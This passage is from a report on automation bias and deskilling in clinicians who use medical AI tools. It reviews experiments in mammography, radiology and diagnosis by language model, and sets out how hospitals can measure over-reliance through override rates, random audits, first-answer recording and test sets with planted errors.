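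These dermatologists mostly under-relied on the AI, but they weren't especially good at spotting its errors either. They switched to its answer slightly more often when it was wrong. However, they moved the slider a little further towards its rating when it was right, which is a finer measure, though they moved only about a tenth of the distance on average in both cases. The count of switches also depends on the researchers' rule that any answer between 41 and 60 was incorrect, so some dermatologists may have moved towards the right answer and still been marked incorrect.

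Dermatologists who reported more trust accepted more of the advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The relationship was weak, with stated trust accounting for about 6% of the variation in reliance between dermatologists.

Several things could explain why the dermatologists held firm when the radiologists did not. They had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They had an average of 15 years' experience and knew that the AI was wrong about one time in five. They also hadn't just seen it be right ten times in a row. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

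### Cancers that the tool did not mark

Both of those studies gave the clinician an explicit wrong answer, so neither measures omission errors separately. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial detection tool and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool's prompts displayed. The researchers had chosen the set to include 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly marked.

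On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. This is better evidence of harm than the 2023 experiment because the same people had read the same images unaided.

The opposite happened with normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, so the readers sent fewer healthy women for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when unaided, but only two did with AI. The tool had placed three prompts on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Low scores like these may have reassured the readers. On this evidence, they were prone to omission errors but not to commission errors.

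In the study by Taib and colleagues, every reader worked without AI first and with AI second, so the results could reflect the order of the sessions rather than the AI. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, which is the pattern the study found. Having half the readers start with AI would have made it possible to separate the two explanations.

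The eye-tracking data count somewhat against that explanation. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' gaze changed only when the tool was wrong. On cancers the tool missed, they fixed their eyes on fewer points per second with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). When the tool wrongly marked a normal mammogram, their fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds).

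The eye-tracking data don't establish why sensitivity fell, although the breast radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that they explained the mechanism. The rate of fixations fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. These averages also don't show whether readers failed to look at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. Failing to look would suggest complacency, while dismissing the cancer would suggest that readers took the missing prompt as evidence that nothing was there.

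Taib and colleagues call their findings consistent with automation bias. This cautious wording seems appropriate for a pilot study of ten readers. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, and all the prompts came from one company's product.

An earlier eye-tracking study was more favourable to AI (Hall, 2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different tool. With AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions and their AUC was 4% higher, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change significantly. The two studies are compatible because a prompt can draw a reader's eye to a cancer the tool has found, while the lack of a prompt makes the reader less likely to find a cancer the tool has missed.

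### Wrong advice from a language model

Advice from a language model differs from other automated advice because the doctor usually has to ask for it and gets an argument as well as an answer. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in a randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?*. The 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received its normal suggestions. The other group received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. The graders did not know which group each answer came from.

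NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in the trial consulted the model. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports an average score of 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. The group given advice with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower, and the share of its first-choice diagnoses that were correct was 18.3 points lower.

Patel mistakenly calls this the effect of exposure to AI. Both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the effect of errors in its advice. It did not test whether the doctors would have done better without any advice. It also cannot show that AI-literacy training is useless, because every doctor in the trial was trained. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect these doctors from the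 errors.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than it would in a test of accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The experiment tested how doctors respond to plausible wrong suggestions, which a better model would produce less often.

### Failing to learn from outcomes

The doctors in that trial could not find out during a case that the advice was wrong. A hospital might hope that its staff will notice a bad tool over time, as they see what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors.

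Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

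In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so they withheld an effective treatment from almost half of the second group. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but on average they rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

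In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The 118 doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

Acting on the AI's classification made it look correct. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. At a 70% recovery rate among treated patients in both groups, that doctor would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 12 in the second. Anyone who compared the number of recoveries without dividing by the number of patients treated would have thought the AI was right. Clinicians in real hospitals could make the same mistake if they mostly treat the patients the software picks out.

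Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been sensible to defer to the AI. The disease was invented, so the doctors had no prior knowledge to check the AI's advice against, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. This is a fair defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings in the second experiment, because by then the average doctor had left about 25 patients untreated and seen most of them recover.

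The experiments were also limited because participants came from an online panel and reported their own profession, and because there was no comparison group with human labels or no labels. In earlier experiments by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. The doctors may therefore have been responding to an official-looking label rather than to AI as such. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

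### When the wrong advice comes from a colleague

An older experiment directly tested whether it matters if doctors think advice comes from a machine. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

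Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to the accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses. Whatever the label, radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38 points. Here too, stated opinion did not match behaviour. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but were misled by it just as much.

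Individual doctors varied widely. Among the internal and emergency medicine doctors, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 17% were right both times. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong both times and 28% were right both times. Each doctor received wrong advice only twice, so some of this variation must be luck. As in the 2023 mammography study, nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so some of the wrong diagnoses would have happened anyway.

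Gaube and colleagues suggest anchoring as one explanation. Once doctors have seen a diagnosis, they may look for features that fit it. If so, much of what researchers call automation bias is a general weakness in how people take advice, and a hospital would not get rid of it by replacing its software with a second human opinion.

Software still differs from a colleague in ways that matter for safety. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can discuss the answer. A tool often displays its output before the doctor has formed a view. Its output also covers every case in the department, so one fault can mislead the whole staff in the same way about the same kind of patient.

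### Why planted errors do not give a rate for practice

In all these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

| Study | Share of cases with wrong AI output |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues (after the first ten) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| AI-literacy trial, group with planted errors | 3 of 6 (50%) |
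| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Researchers plant errors in the tool's output to keep these experiments short enough to run. If a tool were wrong on 1 mammogram in 100, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 to see 12 errors. Because the errors are planted, the results show how people respond to an error but not how often errors harm patients.

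Suppose 10,000 women attend a screening programme and 60 have breast cancer. In the NHS study, the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, or 35%. At that rate, 21 of the 60 cancers would go unmarked. If readers' sensitivity on those cancers fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about seven more than they would unaided. If the tool missed only 10% of cancers, six would go unmarked and readers would miss about two more. Neither figure allows for the extra cancers that readers find because the tool marked them. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers overall, so any losses of this kind were smaller than the gains.

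Even this calculation assumes that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is doubtful. Radiologists who often see bad suggestions may start to check more carefully, while those who have seen hundreds of good ones may stop checking. In an editorial that Hall quotes in the 2026 article, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a tool performing well might overlook a change after a software update. An experiment with many errors could therefore underestimate how readily clinicians follow a rare one.

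The kind of error also matters, because real tools often fail on images that people find difficult too, and the clinician might have missed the finding anyway. An invented error can fall on an easy image, where following it does more damage. The proportion of images showing cancer matters as well. In the NHS study, two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, while radiologists in MASAI found about six cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in most images will probably search differently from one who expects it in hardly any. For this reason, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) set out to study the effect of high prevalence in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, using a set in which half the women had cancer.

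A hospital therefore cannot take 19.8%, 39% or any other figure from these experiments as an estimate of what its own staff do.

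## Detecting automation bias in routine hospital data

A hospital that wants to know how its staff respond to a tool's errors usually starts with the override rate, the share of the tool's outputs that clinicians reject or change. Software can log this automatically, without anyone having to determine the correct answer in each case. The agreement rate is the remaining share, so if clinicians override 5% of outputs, the agreement rate is 95%. A high or rising agreement rate does not by itself show automation bias, because clinicians also agree with a tool when it is right.

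### Two departments with the same override rate

Suppose two departments each handle 1,000 cases that need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot. Both use the same AI tool, and it is wrong in 50 cases.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 80% (40 of 50) |
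| Final errors | 20 | 80 |

With a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. Department A made 20 errors by accepting 10 wrong outputs and rejecting 10 right ones. Department B made 80 by accepting 40 wrong outputs and rejecting 40 right ones. The AI alone would have made 50 errors, so staff decisions reduced errors by 30 in A and increased them by 30 in B. Both departments overrode the AI 50 times, so a dashboard of override rates would show no difference between them.

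If the staff in B accepted every output without thinking, their agreement rate would rise to 100% and their errors would fall from 80 to 50. The dashboard would correctly show signs of growing automation bias, even though patients were getting better answers.

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *a* the share of its wrong advice that clinicians accept, and *r* the share of its right advice that they reject.

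- Override rate = *e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)*r*
- Final error rate = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*r*

The log records only the override rate, so even a hospital that knows *e* has one equation with two unknowns. Combining the two lines gives a final error rate equal to the override rate, minus *e*, plus 2*ea*. In the example, the override rate and *e* are both 5%, so the final error rate is 10% of *a*, which is 2% in Department A and 8% in Department B. The hospital therefore needs *a* to calculate the final error rate, and it can't find *a* without knowing which outputs were wrong.

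### When rejections fell from 30% to 12%

Figures from real deployments are ambiguous in the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scans came from eight hospital sites that introduced an AI detection tool between August 2019 and July 2022. On scans read after the tool was introduced, radiologists agreed with it 96.7% of the time.

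Within that average, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from about 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second. Because the tool flagged only about 11% of scans, this raised overall agreement by only roughly two percentage points. When the tool found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. A hospital that logs overrides should therefore at least separate those for positive outputs from those for negative outputs.

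Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The hospital's incentives may also have encouraged agreement, since a radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag can be blamed. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the diagnoses came from the radiologists' own reports, with no independent reference standard.

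Later scans, an obvious substitute, did not help much here. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had first rejected a flag, 31% had a second scan on which radiologist and tool both found a clot. Judging by the published percentages, this group contained only about 26 patients. A clot can also form between two scans. Doctors tend to rescan the patients who still worry them, so the group is not typical.

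Results for individual radiologists need similar caution. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, while the rate at the 95th percentile fell from 65% to 30% and then rose to about 50% by the fifth year. But half the radiologists read no more than about five of these scans a month, which would mean around seven flags a year. A radiologist who rejects none of seven flags may be deferring to the tool or may have seen seven obvious clots.

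### The pilot in Leeds and Glasgow

Some monitoring products treat agreement between clinicians and the AI as an indicator of automation bias. Newton's Tree, a British health technology company, has piloted a dashboard called FAMOS that tracks the quality of incoming images, the pattern of the AI's outputs and how often clinicians agree with them. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that one site showed "higher automation bias", but it does not name the site or give figures for automation bias. Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, wrote the account.

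Fuller results came out in September 2026 in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by Luis, Scarsbrook, Shuaib and colleagues. The paper describes a simulation in which four readers at each of two sites worked through 180 old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting the AI's output each time. Agreement with the AI did not change at one site, but at the other it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, estimated from the published coefficients, and the trend was statistically significant. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* from the MHRA, the British medical devices regulator, identifies the site where agreement rose as Glasgow, not Leeds.

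According to the paper's abstract, the rise suggests "evolving automation bias". The interpretation in the results section is more cautious, with the caveat that the design cannot distinguish bias from well-founded trust without a reference standard. Agreement increased over time for one Glasgow reader but decreased for another, and none of the four readers crossed the limits that the researchers had set for chance variation. The sessions were not matched for difficulty, so some of the change may be due to differences between the X-rays.

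The staff differed too. According to the MHRA, the Glasgow readers were four trainees who did some sessions at night or in the early morning. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working normal hours. Inexperience and tiredness could make automation bias more likely, but they could also change how often readers agree with a correct output.

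The rate at which clinicians agree with a tool is easy to record, and a sudden change in it is a fair reason to review some cases. It is poor evidence against a particular clinician. *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, the supplier's entry on a British government website, suggests that rising agreement could support an investigation when a patient suspects over-reliance, but agreement would also rise if the clinician had learned that the tool was good.

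The pilot's platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. The researchers extracted Glasgow's data too late, so they lost its records of image quality and AI outputs. Before a hospital switches a tool on, it needs to decide how long to keep the logs.

### The blind spot in auditing disagreements

A hospital with time to check only some cases will naturally choose those in which clinician and tool disagreed. On a yes-or-no question one of them must be wrong, and the review shows which one. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, shows what such a review can add to agreement rates. Consultants agreed with the AI on 84% of readings and junior residents on 81%, but when they disagreed, the AI was right 55% of the time against the consultants and 67% of the time against the juniors.

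In the two-department example, a reviewer would look at 50 disagreements in each department and find that the staff were right in 40 of them in A and 10 in B. This is useful, but the review would miss the 10 errors in A and 40 in B where the clinician and the tool gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose a software update then doubles the tool's errors in Department A from 50 to 100, and the staff still catch 40 of them and reject 10 correct outputs. The next audit of disagreements will again show 40 good overrides and 10 bad ones, even though final errors have risen from 20 to 70. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, the researcher Mehrizi says the most dangerous situation is when human and AI look at the same thing and "drift together".

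Radiologists and AI tools do make the same mistakes in practice. *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases* compared a detection tool, radiologists reporting remotely and an expert reference standard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88 between the tool and the radiologists, 0.77 between the tool and the experts, and 0.81 between the radiologists and the experts. The tool and the radiologists agreed with each other more than either agreed with the experts, which implies that they made many of the same mistakes. The tool may not have caused the radiologists' mistakes, because some metastases are hard for anyone to see.

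The Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit for pneumothorax tools can miss cases where a radiologist has accepted an AI error. In the more detailed version, an auditor extracts findings from the radiology reports and matches them to the AI's outputs. If both indicate a pneumothorax, the case counts as a true positive, and if neither does, it counts as a true negative. An expert reviews only the discrepancies.

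This shortcut is tolerable in shadow mode, but once the tool is live, the reports are no longer independent of its output. In the first section's set of 1,000 chest X-rays, the tool flagged 40 of 50 pneumothoraces. Radiologists working without it reported 8 of the 10 it missed. Suppose they report only 4 of those 10 once they can see its output.

| | Shadow mode | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces the tool missed | 10 | 10 |
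| Of those, found by radiologists | 8 | 4 |
| Misses the audit counts | 8 | 4 |
| Tool's sensitivity according to the audit | 83% (40 of 48) | 91% (40 of 44) |
| Tool's true sensitivity | 80% | 80% |

The tool appears to have improved by eight points. In fact it is unchanged, and the radiologists are missing four more patients.

The College's simpler version of the audit is better at finding commission errors, because a reviewer checks every X-ray that the tool flagged, including those where the report agreed with the tool. It would not find a pneumothorax that both the tool and the radiologist had missed. The College also says that full expert review may be unnecessary if the aim is only to detect change and the method stays the same. That holds for many faults in a tool. However, the College's example of a worrying change is a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8%, and growing deference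 to the tool would lower that rate.

Acceptance logs can also mislead a developer. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal for training clinical AI on clinicians' overrides, describes a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Those acceptances contain almost no information about whether the advice was good, but a system can easily treat them as endorsements. A developer that retrained its model on such logs would teach it that the errors clinicians accepted were correct.

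### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of all cases, including those where the clinician agreed with the tool. An expert reads each case without seeing the tool's output or the original report, and a second expert helps settle the doubtful ones. Where pathology or a later outcome is available, it takes precedence over the experts' reading. The auditor can then sort the cases by whether the tool's advice was right and whether the clinician accepted it, and calculate the wrong-advice acceptance rate.

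An auditor must review many cases to estimate how often clinicians accept wrong advice from a tool. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² observations. For an acceptance rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 96 observations. Each one must be a case in which the tool was wrong, so if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the auditor must review about 1,900 randomly chosen cases to find 96 errors.

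| Tool's error rate | Cases for a margin of 20 points (24 errors) | Margin of 10 points (96 errors) | Margin of 5 points (384 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 960 | 3,840 |
| 5% | 480 | 1,920 | 7,680 |
| 1% | 2,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |

An expert spending five minutes on each case would need 160 hours to review 1,920 cases, not counting second opinions. A more accurate tool would take longer to audit, because reviewers would need more cases to find the same number of errors. Most hospitals could not measure a separate rate for each radiologist, since each one would have to encounter 96 errors. Each reader in the FAMOS study saw 180 X-rays, so a tool with a 5% error rate would have shown each of them about nine errors.

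Hospitals can review fewer cases if they accept a less precise estimate. A sample of 480 cases would contain about 24 errors, which is enough to tell a department that accepts 20% of wrong advice from one that accepts 80%. They can also review every disagreement and a random share of the agreements. In Department B, an auditor who reviewed all 50 disagreements and 300 of the 950 agreements would expect to find about 13 shared errors, which scales up to an estimate of about 40. In Department A, the same sample would contain about three. The estimate is less precise than one from a full review, but it takes 350 readings instead of 1,000.

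Language models can take over part of the clerical work. Balci, in *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, reports a talk by Geraldine Dean, who leads on AI at an NHS trust and a radiology company. Dean's team used a language model to extract findings from 100,000 cases in three days, while human reviewers were still working on day 64. The team also tested an on-screen agree-or-disagree button on cases where radiologists and AI were known to agree every time, and the button recorded only 70% agreement. These figures come from a blog post by a company that sells monitoring software, so they deserve some caution. Even if a model extracts every finding perfectly, a person still has to check whether the report was correct.

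A retrospective review is the easiest of these methods to justify ethically because it doesn't change anyone's treatment. However, it will turn up missed disease, so the hospital has to decide before starting who will contact those patients and how quickly. It makes sense to review recent cases, where finding missed disease can still help the patient. Staff will also want to know whether their results could count against them.

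Most published accounts of routine monitoring don't describe counting the AI errors that clinicians accept. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it has released into its radiology practice. According to Luis and colleagues, the clinic's checks cover usage, failures, changes in the incoming data and user feedback. None of these checks would count the errors that radiologists accept.

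### Recording a first answer

A random sample shows how often clinicians end up with the tool's wrong answer. To find out whether the tool led them to it, the hospital also needs to know what they thought before they saw its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, favours a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases where a clinician's first answer was right and the tool's wrong output led them to change it.

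Suppose a hospital finds 96 tool errors for which clinicians had recorded an answer before seeing the output. Their first answer was right in 64 cases and matched the tool's wrong answer in 32. After seeing the output, they switched to the tool's answer in 16 of the 64 and kept the wrong answer in all 32. The wrong-advice acceptance rate is 48 out of 96, or 50%, but the tool changed the answer in only 16 cases, a quarter of those in which it could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the clinician and the tool agreed from the start. In those 32 cases, the tool may have reassured a doubtful clinician or made no difference.

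This precision requires still more cases. If clinicians are initially right in two-thirds of the cases where the tool is wrong, collecting 96 usable errors takes 144 tool errors, or nearly 2,900 cases at a 5% error rate, and each case also takes up the clinician's time.

Some tools show their result before the clinician can record a first read. The pulmonary embolism system moved flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert, but the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Radiologists often began dictating immediately, so if the software saved the draft report when the alert appeared, it could capture a first answer without extra work for anyone. Many of the drafts would probably be too incomplete to use, so a hospital would have to try this on a small number first.

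In an interview with AJMC (2026), an American health care publication, the researcher Bernstein suggests having radiologists read images twice, first without AI and then with it, as a possible safeguard against bias. Recording both readings creates a legal problem, because the record shows when a clinician changed a correct answer. Hospitals should decide who may see the first answers, and whether they belong in the patient's record, before starting to collect them.

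### Withholding the output at random

Clinicians who record a first answer before seeing the AI's output still know that the output is coming. The cleanest comparison is to have the software analyse every case but hide its output in a randomly chosen share of them. Reviewers then determine the correct answer for the cases in both groups. Because the software logs its answer even when it is hidden, the hospital can identify the cases the tool got wrong and compare clinicians who saw the wrong output with those who did not.

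Suppose that when the tool is wrong, clinicians are right 70% of the time without seeing its output and 50% of the time with it. When the tool is right, they are right 90% of the time without the output and 95% with it. In 1,000 cases with 50 tool errors, showing the output causes 10 extra mistakes and prevents about 48. The hospital would have good evidence that wrong outputs cause harm and also good reason to keep the tool, but it could not learn either from override rates.

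The comparison requires many cases because a difference between two groups is harder to estimate precisely than a single rate. With 96 tool errors in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. At a 5% error rate, reviewers would need to read about 3,800 cases to find that many errors.

It also raises the hardest ethical questions, because some patients go without a tool that the hospital bought believing it helps. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses a related practice, in which some patients receive no risk score so that developers can safely update the model. When doctors act on the scores, they prevent some of the predicted harm, so high-risk patients look safer in the data than they were. The paper considers informed consent, telling patients the truth, and equipoise (real uncertainty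 about which option is better).

Equipoise is easiest to defend soon after a tool arrives, when nobody yet knows whether it improves care locally, and much harder to defend if a good trial has already shown a benefit. Hospitals can reduce the risk by revealing the hidden output as soon as the clinician signs the report and having a colleague check any discrepancy the same day. The screen must also say plainly that the AI result is unavailable, because a clinician who only sees no flag may assume that the tool has cleared the patient.

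A hospital can sometimes get a comparison without denying the tool to anyone who would otherwise have had it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the tool's effects using its staggered introduction at their eight sites and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists. A hospital group that must train its sites one at a time could learn something similar by randomizing the order.

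### Test sets with planted errors

Because errors are rare, a hospital can plant them instead of reviewing 1,900 cases to find 96. It assembles old cases whose correct answers it knows, attaches wrong outputs to some of them and asks staff to work through the set away from patients. Twenty clinicians who each see the same five errors produce 100 observations in an afternoon, but these provide less information than 100 separate errors in routine practice because they cover only five images.

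*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* shows that such a test can identify which clinicians are most affected by AI errors. Radiology residents assessed simulated breast-imaging cases with AI estimates of cancer risk, some of them deliberately wrong. They chose the correct management in 126 of 150 assessments (84%) when the estimate was right and 101 of 150 (67%) when it was wrong. Residents early in their training lost the most accuracy, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. A hospital with a similar result would know which group to supervise more closely.

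Such a test is more useful for comparing groups, or one group over time, because its score is not the rate of automation bias in daily practice, as explained in the previous section. A department could test its staff before the tool goes live and again a year later, using new images of similar difficulty. The tool's past mistakes make better test material than invented ones because they resemble the mistakes staff will meet. Some participants should see each image without AI output, so that errors caused by a hard image are not mistaken for automation bias.

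No patient is at risk as long as the wrong outputs stay out of live systems. The staff are being deceived about individual cases, so they should know in advance that some outputs will be wrong. That warning will make them more careful than usual, so they will probably do better on the test than in routine work.

### Timing, clicks and edits

Behavioural traces are the records that software keeps of how people use it, such as how long a clinician took to accept an output, whether they opened the image behind a flag and how much of a draft they changed. They cost almost nothing to collect for every case. Very short times can be informative on their own, since a clinician who signs a 400-word AI-drafted note after five seconds cannot have read it.

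Most traces are harder to interpret. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists could hover over an alert to see the suspicious image. Those who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both agreed with the tool's positive findings 81% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group skipped the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the second examined the evidence closely and found reasons to disagree with the tool. If so, a rule that treated infrequent hovering as a sign of automation bias would flag the radiologists who relied on the tool least.

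Decision speed is no more reliable as a sign of automation bias. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a randomised experiment with 30 pharmacists checking medicines. An AI that displayed its uncertainty sped up their decisions and protected them against bad advice to approve a wrongly filled prescription. An AI that gave its verdict without explanation slowed them down, and its bad advice made them less accurate. Decision time also depends on the case. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the NHS mammography study took 34 seconds when the tool displayed four or more prompts and 25 seconds when it displayed none.

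Logs can also be less precise than they look. In the pulmonary embolism data, every recorded hover lasted one minute, presumably because of how the system stored the time. Radiologists finalised reports an average of 26 minutes sooner when they had hovered, but the median difference was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very long delays must account for most of the average.

Combining two traces, how much clinicians change the AI's output and how long they take, can give a more specific warning. When AI outlines an organ or tumour on a scan (segmentation), a clinician usually corrects the outline by hand. The standard measure of overlap between the two outlines is the Dice similarity coefficient, which is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 square millimetres and they share 90, the coefficient is 0.90. In *ESR Essentials*, guidance from a European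 imaging informatics society, Chupetlovska, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues (2025) warn that automation bias may be at work if the overlap rises over time while the radiologist's adjustment time falls and the AI model stays the same.

The warning makes sense because the corrected outline is the reference standard, so the AI's score rises when a radiologist makes fewer corrections. If overlap goes from 0.90 to 0.98 and editing time drops from six minutes to two, the model looks better although nobody has changed it. The explanation may be innocent, such as easier cases, clearer scans or radiologists who have learned which small corrections don't affect treatment. To find out, the hospital can ask a colleague to outline a random sample of the scans without seeing the AI's version. If the AI's overlap with those outlines is still 0.90, the radiologists are leaving in errors they used to correct,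 and somebody needs to check whether those errors matter for the patients.

Activity traces can make staff feel watched, and people who know the hospital counts their clicks can easily click more. The traces are safest when used to choose cases for review, with the results kept out of individual appraisals.

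## What counts as deskilling, and when it matters

Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a clinician once had, because a tool now does the work that exercised it. Unlike automation bias, which affects what clinicians do while a tool is running, deskilling shows when the tool is off. For example, a radiologist who used to find most small pneumothoraces finds fewer of them, after three years of working with a detection tool, on days when the tool is unavailable.

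The term "deskilling" predates medical AI. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, trace it to Braverman, who wrote in 1974 about employers splitting work into standard tasks that need less expertise. Medical writers use it loosely. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition under which clinicians are deskilled when they have "reduced opportunities to exercise particular skills". Less practice may cause deskilling, but it is not the same thing. Under this definition, clinicians could count as deskilled on the day their hospital starts using a tool, before their skills have declined.

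### Kinds of skill loss

Berzin and Topol's short *Lancet* article of October 2025 distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling and mis-skilling. Natali and colleagues add "upskilling inhibition", the loss of chances to learn. The table applies these terms to a pneumothorax tool and contrasts them with a deliberate change in what clinicians need to know.

| | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
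| Deskilling | A clinician loses a skill they had | An experienced radiologist finds fewer pneumothoraces unaided than before |
| Never-skilling | A clinician fails to acquire the skill | A trainee who has always seen the tool's flags cannot search an X-ray alone |
| Mis-skilling | A clinician learns the tool's errors as correct | After many false flags, a doctor reads skin folds as collapsed lungs even with the tool off |
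| Loss of chances to learn | The tool removes the work that teaches | Trainees see the answer to every hard case before they attempt it |
| Deliberate change | A department decides that staff need a different skill | Trainees learn to check the software's measurements instead of measuring by hand |

Each kind of skill loss needs a different comparison. To detect deskilling, a hospital can compare clinicians' current scores with their earlier ones. A trainee who never had the skill has no earlier score, so the hospital has to use a fixed standard or previous trainees at the same stage. Mis-skilling may not lower a clinician's overall score much, but their unaided errors will start to resemble the tool's.

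*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 framework paper, treats abandoning a correct answer after wrong AI advice as evidence of mis-skilling. This seems too broad, because a single instance is over-reliance and becomes mis-skilling only if the clinician later makes the same mistake without the tool. The paper is more persuasive in arguing that expertise is uneven. A consultant facing an unfamiliar condition may be no better prepared than a trainee, so never-skilling can also affect experienced clinicians.

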